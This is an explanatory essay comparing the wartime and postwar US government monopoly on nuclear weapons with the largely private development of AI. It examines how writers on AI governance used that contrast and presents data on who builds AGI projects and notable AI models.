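# State monopoly in nuclear weapons and private development of AI: what the contrast meant for AI governance

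## How did nuclear weapons become a government monopoly?

Governments built and paid for the first nuclear weapons, owned the factories and the explosive material, and decided whether to drop the bombs. Modern artificial intelligence (AI) has come mostly from companies and universities. People who study AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties and institutions that could steer the technology, have often looked to nuclear history for guidance. Before 2023, several warned that this difference in ownership limits how far those lessons apply to AI.

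In a state monopoly, only governments can own, fund or build a technology, either because the law forbids everyone else or because nobody else is able to. American nuclear weapons fitted that description fairly well by the end of 1946. Seven years earlier, there was only a new result in physics, which anyone with a journal subscription could read.

### From the laboratory to five state programmes

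In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, at a research institute in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei struck by neutrons broke into two roughly equal pieces. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If enough of them do, they start a chain reaction, which a nuclear bomb allows to run uncontrolled.

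Hahn published almost immediately, and university physicists in several countries took up the subject. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, records that academic scientists did most of the American work of 1939 and 1940 in university laboratories, funded mainly by private foundations. The federal government first provided money in February 1940, when a request for materials for chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University prompted it to spend $6,000.

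Other governments moved sooner. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the wartime programmes of five powers and treats them as something close to a natural experiment. The German war office started a secret project in the spring of 1939. Britain followed in 1940, and in 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. Japan had about 100 researchers at work soon after 1941. The Soviet Union started an official programme in 1939, suspended it when Germany invaded, and revived it in 1943 with about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The American programme spent its first three years under a slow and badly funded committee, until the British findings and the scientists who brought them across the Atlantic sped up the effort.

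Only the American programme produced a weapon before the war ended. The Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The British lacked the resources for a full programme during the war and sent their scientists to join the American one. Japan ran short of nearly everything. The Soviet Union did not test a weapon until 1949. Government backing was not enough by itself, since these four other governments backed the idea and failed to finish in time.

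### The scale of the Manhattan Project

A bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium enriched in uranium-235. This isotope makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by repeatedly exploiting a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium forms when the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can then extract it. The Manhattan Project, as the American programme became known after the Army took charge in 1942, pursued both routes at once because nobody knew which would succeed.

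Ord puts the cost of the Manhattan Project up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand, and turnover was so high that around 500,000 worked on the project at some point. Gosling gives a slightly higher peak of 130,000.

Manhattan Project spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), according to Ord's detailed account. An earlier passage in the same report gives "about a two-thousandth", or 0.05%, which is too low. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congress, also calculates 0.4% of GDP for the peak year, along with 1% of federal spending. Both rely on the same official expenditure tables, so their agreement is a check on the arithmetic but not on the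 underlying accounts. Stine's total of $2.2 billion is higher than Ord's because it runs through 1946.

Most of the money went on making fissile material. The table combines Ord's cost shares with the main contractors that built or ran each site.

| Site | Work | Share of cost | Main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment, test reactor | 60% | Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, Kellex, Stone & Webster, DuPont |
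| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | 20% | DuPont |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design | 4% | University of California |

Research and development outside Los Alamos took another 4%. The physicists people remember therefore cost relatively little, but they were the one resource that more money could not quickly increase.

### How the monopoly formed

Cost helped make nuclear weapons a government monopoly. By Ord's reckoning, nine days of American war spending would have covered the whole Manhattan Project, but the combination of a large outlay and a good chance of getting nothing back would have deterred anyone else. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder forfeits the bid and only the winner takes a prize. Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company, told the Army in late 1942 that plutonium might be mass-produced by 1945 at best and that the odds were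 low. According to Stine, the original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, and the final bill over a somewhat longer period was roughly fifteen times that. There was also no commercial market for the product, so a company that gambled its own capital would have had only one possible customer.

High-grade uranium ore came from few places, and a private firm owned the richest of it. Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive, had shipped about 1,250 metric tons from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island, where it sat while officials in Washington left his letters unanswered for months. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) describes how an Army officer bought the whole stockpile in September 1942, almost as soon as he learned about it. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade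 ore.

That hold on ore could not last, as Ord points out, because low-grade ore is common. The firmer bottleneck was turning ore into fissile material. In the 1940s this required reactors like those at Hanford or plants on the scale of Oak Ridge, where the main enrichment building was the largest factory under one roof in the world. Fissile material is also a physical substance that an owner can weigh, lock up and count in and out of a building, and its radiation can reveal its presence. An authority that holds the plants and keeps records of the material therefore has a fair idea of who could make a bomb.

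War gave the government powers it would have struggled to get in peacetime. At Oak Ridge the Army took 59,000 acres, and about 3,000 residents left their homes within weeks. The Army also borrowed nearly 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind magnets when copper ran short. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check". Scientists first agreed among themselves to keep the work secret, and the law later required secrecy, which kept the details from rivals and the public.

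Patents were a less obvious means of government control. The law professor Picker (2014) quotes Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, on the rule that scientific and industrial staff had to assign their rights in any atomic invention to their governments. According to the public broadcaster WVIA (2008), officials worried that scientists who owned patents would use them to control what happened to their inventions, and that somebody abroad might patent an idea first. The physicist Leo Szilard held a patent on the chain reaction and fought the Manhattan Project over payment for it. In *Patenting the bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes the policy as a secret attempt to monopolise patent rights over nuclear energy as well as weapons, improvised by administrators who did not know what legal regime would follow the war.

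Congress wrote the government monopoly into law in August 1946, after ten months of argument, mostly about which part of the government should be in charge. Many Manhattan Project scientists objected to a bill that would have kept the Army dominant, and they won a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Private ownership of nuclear weapons production was not seriously debated.

The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, built the monopoly around fissile material:

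- The Commission became the owner of all fissile material in the country, including any that a private researcher might lawfully produce later. The researcher would get compensation but could never hold title.
- Nobody else could own a plant for producing it. Congress excepted research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.
- Nobody could make or possess an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority, and the Commission itself could make them only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year.
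- The Patent Office could grant no patent on an invention useful solely for weapons or for producing fissile material. Congress revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation, and required inventors to report new discoveries to the Commission.

Violating the ownership rules could bring five years in prison, or death if the offender meant to injure the United States. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was out of the ground.

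The Act applied only to people within American jurisdiction. Other countries established state control in their own ways, which was fairly easy for the Soviet Union because it had no private industry to exclude.

### What the 1954 Act gave back

The 1946 law ruled out private nuclear power stations. Congress allowed the Commission to license civilian uses of atomic energy, but barred licences for any activity that produced fissile material. A uranium reactor makes plutonium, which is fissile, as it runs.

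Eight years later, the U.S. Congress replaced the 1946 law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. Companies could now build, own and run power reactors under licence. They could also hold the fuel, though the government kept legal title to it until a 1964 law permitted private ownership. Congress also narrowed the patent ban to inventions useful only in weapons, so firms could patent a better enrichment process. To prevent private bottlenecks, *42 USC 2183* let the Commission order a patent holder to license an invention of primary importance to the field. Congress left the ban on private nuclear weapons unchanged.

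The US government's broad monopoly over nuclear technology lasted about eight years. After that, it kept a monopoly over weapons and required permits for nearly everything else. Accounts that describe nuclear technology as reserved for the state often do not distinguish between the weapons monopoly and the permit system. By the 1960s, utilities were financing reactors with their own money, while the government still decided how many warheads to build.

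### Companies inside the monopoly

Even in wartime, the state did little of the building itself. Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, had no staff able to design a plutonium plant, so he turned to firms whose experience was closest to what he needed. DuPont designed, built and operated Hanford. Kellex, which the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg created for the job, designed the main enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and Union Carbide ran it. Mallinckrodt, a chemical company, purified uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists General Electric, Westinghouse, Chrysler, Monsanto and dozens of smaller companies among the others involved.

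DuPont was reluctant to build Hanford, as its agreement with the government, the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, documents at length. Groves needed a telephone call from President Roosevelt to persuade the company's president. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering from the First World War. It accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs, gave the government all patents from the work, and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. The government also indemnified the company. A later Department of Energy review fairly describes DuPont and the University of Chicago as agents of the government.

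DuPont had promised to leave nuclear work, but it soon returned. Time reported in *how to make a buck* that the company had signed up to build the plant for the hydrogen bomb, again for a dollar. By then General Electric was running Hanford. Both firms have since left, but contractors still operate the American weapons laboratories and factories for the government.

The state's monopoly depended on private skill, and a firm with skills that nobody else had could bargain. DuPont bargained over its liability and its authority on the plutonium project, but it put up no capital and owned neither the plants nor their output. It could have declined the contract, and Groves would then have had to find a worse contractor and perhaps lose time, but it could not have kept the plutonium or sold it to someone else. Under the 1946 Act, contractors even needed the Commission's permission to subcontract,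 and they had to submit to frequent inspection.

### The Khan network

A more serious challenge to the monopoly came from abroad with the gas centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The Manhattan Project's leaders dropped it in November 1942 because the prototypes kept breaking, but small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work after the war. Ord puts its efficiency at about 50 times that of the other methods. Enrichment no longer required the biggest factory in the world, and the cost barrier that had protected the state monopoly became much lower.

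Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led the programme that enriched uranium for its nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s he and a ring of businessmen and engineers sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made components and a trading firm in Dubai shipped them. Libya also received drawings for a bomb. The network collapsed after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

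Khan's network showed that governments were not the only ones able to make and trade enrichment equipment, but it is weaker evidence about weapons. No company, armed group or individual is known to have built a nuclear weapon. All three of the network's known customers were states, and Libya, which bought the most complete package, never got a working enrichment plant from it. Khan is also hard to classify as a private supplier, because he ran a government laboratory and people still dispute how much Pakistan's military leaders knew or approved.

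### Which parts belonged to the state alone

The government monopoly is clearest in the ownership of the weapons themselves. Governments have owned every known nuclear weapon. The US government also owned all the fissile material in the country from 1946 to 1964, after which the law let companies own reactor fuel. But the ore was often private property, and much of the practical knowledge remained with company engineers.

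The government came to dominate funding for nuclear research later than accounts of the bomb usually suggest. Private foundations paid for much of the American work until federal money became available in 1940 and 1941. From 1942 the government funded essentially everything. It paid DuPont its costs plus one dollar for Hanford, so the company stood to make no real profit there whether or not the bomb worked.

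The decision to build nuclear weapons belonged to governments, although private individuals did a great deal to bring it about. Szilard drafted the warning that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence campaigned for a bigger programme in 1941, but they could not commit the money themselves. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, his chief science administrator, not to go beyond research and development without new authority. Roosevelt gave approval in January 1942 and agreed to full-scale plants that December. Gosling sees a series of incremental commitments rather than a single decision, but the President approved each one that mattered.

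Contractors had no say in decisions about using the bomb, and scientists had very little. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago's laboratory urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. A committee of officials and advisers recommended using it as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson and the Army Chief of Staff, George Marshall, issued the order on 25 July, and after two bombings President Truman personally held back a third. Of the four elements, use was the one in which private actors had the smallest part, and the only one that no later law opened to them.

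## What contrast did writers on AI governance draw?

Writers who compare AI with the bomb often say that governments built the bomb, while companies are building AI. This contrast combines five claims, about who pays for the work, who owns the results, who holds the knowledge, who decides what to build, and whom an agreement could bind. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. At Hanford, the government paid, owned the plutonium and made the decisions, while DuPont's engineers held much of the knowledge. Similarly, governments might still be able to restrain AI companies that employ the best researchers, so a writer who claims they can't needs separate evidence.

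### Joy's warning about commerce

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to human extinction. He included AI under robotics and thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

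Joy contrasted these technologies with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which governments had developed in their own laboratories, largely for military use. He wrote that the newer technologies were being developed "almost exclusively" by corporations, for profit. He overstated this even by his own account, since he placed the world's largest robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University.

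The contrast starts with money, but most of Joy's fear is about knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large facilities. He expected the newer technologies to need neither, so that individuals or small groups could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. Worse, the products might copy themselves, so that a machine or organism could spread from a single release, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

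This fear doesn't depend on who owns the research. A commercial technology may still require a plant the size of Oak Ridge, and then a government knows where to send inspectors. If knowledge alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, it can leak from a public laboratory as well as a private one.

Joy's remedy was relinquishment: people would agree to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and to leave some kinds of knowledge unpursued. The parties would then need a way to verify that others were complying. He thought this had been simpler in 1945. Nuclear technology divided reasonably well into civilian and military uses, outsiders could detect atomic tests and measure radioactivity, and governments could keep weapons research inside laboratories such as Los Alamos. With the newer technologies, inspectors would have to visit commercial firms on an unprecedented scale and look for forbidden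 work that closely resembled permitted work. The firms would resist exposing proprietary information. Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property, along with an ethical code that would commit scientists and engineers to blowing the whistle.

He probably made 1945 too simple, since a civilian power reactor also produces plutonium.

Joy found hope in the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, and in the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. In the American case, however, the government stopped a programme that it owned and paid for. Joy acknowledged that the next task would involve technologies much more commercial than military, but he gave no example of a state persuading an industry to abandon a profitable line of research.

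Joy did not think government ownership had kept the bomb under control either. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's surrender had removed its original purpose, and he quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the United States dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or foresight to say no. In 2000 he saw similar momentum, driven by profit and competition rather than war.

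### Talent outside government

By 2017 the discussion had moved to AI itself, and some of it concerned national security. In the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan proposed three goals for American policy: preserve technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and reduce the risk of catastrophe. They looked at nuclear weapons and three other technologies, and observed that most advances in AI research were coming from the private sector and academia.

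Their claim is about knowledge. If it's right, the first two goals are closely tied, because a government that makes few of the advances itself depends on companies and universities for whatever lead the country has. But the wartime government also relied on industry and universities for engineers and physicists. It had the money and legal powers to bring them in, and the war made them willing to come. Much of the talent was always outside government, so the main change since then may be in the government's ability to recruit it.

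In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral fellow at the University of Copenhagen, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. Institutions that entrench a norm can slow or reverse the spread of a weapon. Organised communities of experts can advance arms control. Many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex systems produce in ordinary operation, so promises of human control offer inadequate protection.

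Maas conceded that the two technologies differ in key ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a literature review, cites him as saying that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and that it is hard to monitor. Neither difference concerns private ownership, which matters less to his question because whoever writes the software, the military that uses it belongs to a government, and governments sign treaties. Ownership could matter more for his second lesson, since many of the experts such a community would need now work for companies with a stake in its conclusions.

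Officials, companies and researchers met at the United Nations in New York in August 2019 to discuss military uses of AI. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), private firms and academic institutions were doing most AI development, mostly for civilian purposes. In one of the discussion papers, Vadim Kozyulin observed that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google had created most AI tools and then offered them to the military. The organisers concluded that companies should take part in the talks, and participants suggested giving industry a place on the committees that review new weapons. These fairly modest proposals did not depend on settling who controls AI.

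### Zaidi and Dafoe's list

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe went back to the years from 1943 to 1951, when scientists and officials debated whether to put atomic energy under international control. They wanted to know how such schemes gain support and how they lose it. Before drawing any lessons, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, gave seven ways in which nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI:

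- The private sector develops and deploys most AI, and will probably go on advancing it whatever governments do. States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades.
- Governments guarded nuclear technology closely, although the basic science was widely known. AI research is more international and more public.
- AI is already a major economic technology, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. In the 1940s nuclear technology existed in a few places and its economic value was unclear.
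- People can easily understand how a nuclear weapon is dangerous. The accident risks from AI are subtler, rest more on theory, or sound fantastic.
- AI accidents are probably harder to manage, because bombs and power plants are not complex adaptive systems.
- A state can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without its help. Controlling the nuclear supply chain also seems to disrupt industry relatively little.
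- Nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. AI has no obvious plateau of that kind.

The first entry's description fits the period studied very well, but it fits the "earliest decades" somewhat less well, since American utilities were financing their own reactors by the 1960s. Its prediction that AI companies would press on regardless is much bolder, and private ownership doesn't establish it. Companies operate under law, and the 1946 Act shows how far Congress can go in taking a technology out of private hands. The prediction would need evidence that governments lack the will or the means to stop the companies, or that the work could easily move to another country.

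Zaidi and Dafoe were right to list secrecy and verification separately from private involvement, because who owns a technology is a different question from whether anyone can check it. A government that ran its own AI laboratory would still be working with software, which an inspector cannot weigh or count. Inspectors can measure the radioactive metal in an enrichment plant even if the plant is private.

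They also disagree with Joy about the 1940s. In their account, policymakers ruled out a simple ban because they saw that the same technology carried both the promise and the danger.

A second list covers differences in historical setting. Some make the present look easier, because the negotiators of 1946 represented powers that had incompatible political and economic systems and knew less about each other than today's great powers do. Others make it look harder, because the bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war and had already destroyed two cities. Since the differences point both ways, counting them doesn't settle how far the lessons apply.

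Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they have only one historical case, and that a single large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore pay more attention to how people reasoned at each stage than to the final failure. Because of this focus, the ownership objection does not affect much of their work. A frightened government may take up a radical proposal and then muddle through the details whether or not it owns the technology. The objection applies more strongly to the episode that interests them most, in which influential Americans seriously considered giving up their own government's monopoly. A government that owns none of the leading AI systems has no such monopoly to give up, and would first have to impose terms on companies.

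The list from the original study also appears in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

### Ord's expectation

Ord gave the contrast much less space. At the start of his 2022 report he named three major differences from the 1940s: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and instead of competing national programmes "we may well have more companies involved, and even open ...". The hedge is appropriate because he was writing about synthetic biology and nanotechnology as well as AI. He advised reading the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, useful for its warnings but no substitute for a map.

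Much of Ord's material, such as his account of which technical steps proved hardest, applies regardless of who employs the engineers. His comparison of the five wartime programmes is more limited, because it shows how governments with roughly similar motives fared under different conditions. A company that has to earn its money back, or a university group that wants to publish, might choose differently at almost every stage.

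The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were colleagues developing the same comparison. Maas was a research affiliate of the Oxford centre that published Zaidi and Dafoe's study, and Ord worked at the institute that housed the centre. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Maas and thank Ord for his work on the earlier period. Ord's work and the longer list also both treated private control of AI as background and offered no figures for it.

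### Kissinger and Allison

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison described three important differences between AI and nuclear weapons in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2023). The first was that private companies were leading AI development. They wrote that scientists at Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms were far ahead of any comparable government effort. These companies were also competing so fiercely that national interests were "certain to be underweighted" when the companies traded risk against reward. The second difference was that AI is digital, whereas warheads are physical objects that a rival can count. The third was speed, since arms control had taken decades and AI was developing too fast to allow that much time.

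The first difference combines a claim about knowledge with one about decisions, and they didn't give enough support for the word "certain". Competition pushes companies to take risks, but it can push governments into dangerous choices too. According to the same article, the American and Soviet governments, with national interests in mind, built up arsenals of more than 60,000 nuclear weapons at their height.

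Kissinger and Allison also worried more about rivalry between states than about private ownership. They dismissed calls for a six-month pause, for the abolition of AI and for a global controlling body because each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They argued that no great power had ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. That argument would apply equally if governments owned every AI laboratory.

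Kissinger and Allison's proposals also relied on governments. They wanted the United States to set up a national commission and require companies to test new models for extreme risks before release. They also wanted President Biden and President Xi to meet and explain how each country was keeping its own companies from creating risks for others. Later, they suggested, there might be an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. These proposals depend on companies obeying their own governments. Kissinger and Allison thought this was manageable partly because only two countries could train the most advanced models at the time.

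The table sorts the passages in which each author drew the contrast by the claims they made there.

| | Who pays | Who owns | Who holds the knowledge | Who decides | Whom an agreement could bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Companies, for profit | Companies, as proprietary information | Eventually, individuals and small groups | Nobody in particular, because competition drives the work | Firms and researchers |
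| Allen and Chan | – | – | Companies and universities | – | – |
| Zaidi and Dafoe | States, for early nuclear work | – | A broad international public | Companies, whatever governments do | States, though AI is harder to verify |
| Ord | – | – | Partly open academic groups | Companies and academics | – |
| Kissinger and Allison | – | – | Company scientists | Companies, in competition | The United States and China first |

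These writers rarely discussed legal ownership of the technology, which was central to the 1946 Act. When they wrote that AI was in private hands, they mostly meant that companies had the skilled people and decided what those people worked on.

Other comparisons give the point less weight. A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) lists features that AI has and nuclear weapons lack. Private-sector leadership is seventh, well below AI's general usefulness and light regulation.

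### What Hatz's review found

By 2025 there were enough of these comparisons for Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to review them systematically. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear experience. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI applications. The review covered the remaining 43 works.

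They fall into four groups, covering the early development of powerful technologies, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. One difference that recurs across the literature is that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on. Hatz doesn't report how many of the 43 mention it.

Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, although critics often treat differences like this one as reasons to drop it. The comparison supplies concepts. One group of writers adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The history of radical schemes such as international control also makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious ideas today. Finally,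 the comparison provides warnings, for example when a difference between the technologies shows that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI.

This contrast is persuasive up to a point, but it is informative only if we know why nuclear policy worked. If inspections succeeded because nuclear material is physical and scarce, then the problem with AI is that it is software, and private ownership is irrelevant. If they succeeded because a few governments controlled all the relevant plants, ownership matters a great deal. Much of the work on agreements that Hatz reviews stresses the first explanation, so several of these writers turn to advanced computer chips, which are physical and have a concentrated supply chain, as a substitute for uranium.

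The selection method also favours the conclusion. The 43 exclude anyone who rejected the analogy in a few pages without working through a nuclear case, and authors who do work through one have generally already decided that it's worth doing. The defence may also justify too much, because if similarities and differences both count in favour of the comparison, it's hard to see what could count against it. Hatz claims only that studying nuclear history is useful, not that its institutions will transfer.

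The review also suggests that the ownership contrast depends on which part of nuclear history is compared with AI. Early studies concentrated on the 1940s, when state control was tightest. Later ones look more at treaties, inspections and the regulation of power stations. The fourth group draws on bodies such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which supervises privately owned reactors. In that comparison, both industries have private operators, and the questions are familiar ones about audits, incident reports and liability. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, though its studies also list technology companies' control over AI among the difficulties for a regulator.

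### Military AI in 2026

In 2026 Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, addressed a position paper to AI researchers, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They repeat all three of Kissinger and Allison's differences in the same order but soften the first. Fujimoto and Benz write that companies "may undervalue" national interests, while Kissinger and Allison had said this was certain.

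Fujimoto and Benz still use nuclear arms control as their main model. They argue that it dealt with risks of comparable size, that it provides the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements each could check, and that AI researchers already know its basic ideas. They accept that no analogy is exact but prefer a clear one to several partial ones. Familiarity and clarity have more to do with explaining the problem to an audience than with whether the model fits.

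Their case for giving researchers a leading role rests mainly on gaps in technical knowledge. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for an AI model. Building one will require people who understand these systems, and Kissinger and Allison had described company scientists as far ahead of any government effort.

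Fujimoto and Benz also describe defence contractors forming partnerships with AI companies to put the companies' most capable models to military use. They define a military AI system as one that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use, so a commercial model counts as soon as armed forces adopt it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) had taken a similar approach. It reported the sceptics' argument that a general-purpose civilian technology would be exceptionally hard to control, agreed that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible, and proposed limits on particular uses. Private ownership is a smaller problem for such rules because governments are the ones that have to obey them.

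A treaty or other rules on the military use of AI would not cover what companies do with their models elsewhere. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* points to decisions about whether and how to release an advanced model, which can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. Companies can make these decisions before any army has adopted the model.

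## How far was AI really in private hands?

Most writers who described AI as a private technology treated this as common knowledge, but Allen and Chan reported that the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $12 billion on research and development of all kinds that year, though it did not publish how much of that went to AI.

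A broader estimate by the Congressional Research Service (2019), which briefs members of Congress, put American technology companies' investment in AI at $20 billion to $30 billion in 2016. The Pentagon's unclassified AI contracts came to just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016.

By these figures, companies outspent the federal government by at least eighteen to one. The ratio for research alone was probably lower, because company investment can include buying start-ups and fitting existing methods into products. The government figures also exclude classified work, and outsiders can't tell how much that would change the ratio. Pentagon spending then grew quickly. The department proposed $2.5 billion in unclassified AI investment for fiscal 2021 and already had about 600 projects under way, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The proposed sum was still about a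 tenth of what companies had spent five years earlier.

### Projects aiming at general intelligence

Total spending on AI includes a lot of advertising and shopping software, which has little to do with the catastrophes that worried Joy or Ord. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, looked at something closer to their concerns by searching for projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) found 45 such projects, most of them academic or corporate and most in the United States.

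Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72 projects. They also reclassified the 2017 projects under their new rules and added those the first search had missed.

| Where the project was based | 2017, first search | 2017, with later additions | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
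| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company listed on a stock exchange | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| University | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the totals because a few projects had two homes.

Universities far outnumbered private companies in the first search, and the reverse was true by 2020, mostly because the search method changed. The second search used Crunchbase, a database of companies, which supplied 14 of the 29 private companies new to the list. With the later additions included, private companies rose from 32 to 39 and universities fell from 21 to 15.

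Even the smaller rise may be too large. Of the 45 projects in the first survey, 12 had stopped within three years, compared with only one of the 25 that the later search added for 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues doubted that they had missed many defunct projects, since online profiles tend to stay up after projects end, but the failure rate among the added projects looks suspiciously low. If short-lived start-ups are missing from the middle column, companies were already more common in 2017 than it shows, and the later rise was smaller.

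Fitzgerald and colleagues found only three government AGI projects in 2020. Two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a French state research institute shared the third with a university. They found no large government or military project, and concluded that governments might matter more as regulators of AGI than as builders of it. They relied on public information and searched mainly in English, so they could not have found a secret programme.

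Nine of the 72 projects had military connections, under a definition broad enough to include a grant for basic research. Seven were American, and most of those had money from the Office of Naval Research or the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Cyc, a long-running project in Texas, worked for defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis. The two Chinese projects had collaborated with a military medical academy. Nine is a minimum, because the survey ruled out a connection for only two projects and left the other 61 undetermined. The reported decline from ten in 2017 is doubtful, since the text lists only nine for that year as well.

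A count of projects also gives a lone programmer the same weight as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, even though the largest projects had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two projects in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, which tried to simulate brains and received government money meant to advance medicine. Measuring projects by staff instead of counting them therefore makes public funding look much more important, although neither Lausanne project led to the AI models that people use today.

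Those models come from deep learning, in which developers train large networks of simple computing units on data. Because there were too many deep-learning projects to survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues included only those that explicitly aimed at AGI. Their survey is decent evidence that governments were not openly racing to build AGI, but much weaker evidence about who was developing the technology that led to those models.

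### Who released the leading models

Stanford University's annual AI Index covers deep learning better. It uses a list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. The 2023 edition, the closest to when most of these comparisons appeared, counted 32 notable models from industry and three from academia in 2022. Universities had released more notable models than companies did until 2014.

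Industry's lead has since grown. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of 95 notable models to industry, five to companies and universities working together, one to academia and two to other organisations. It has no separate category for government, so a state laboratory working alone would presumably come under "other", which contains only two models. The list is selective, and it would not include a model that a government kept secret.

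OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 models. Developers also disclose less than they used to. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 2025 models and made it open source for four. In 2020, Stanford HAI counted about equal numbers of each. Zaidi and Dafoe's description of AI research as unusually public was therefore reasonable when they wrote it, but it is now less accurate than their description of the field as mostly private.

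### Private money in 2026

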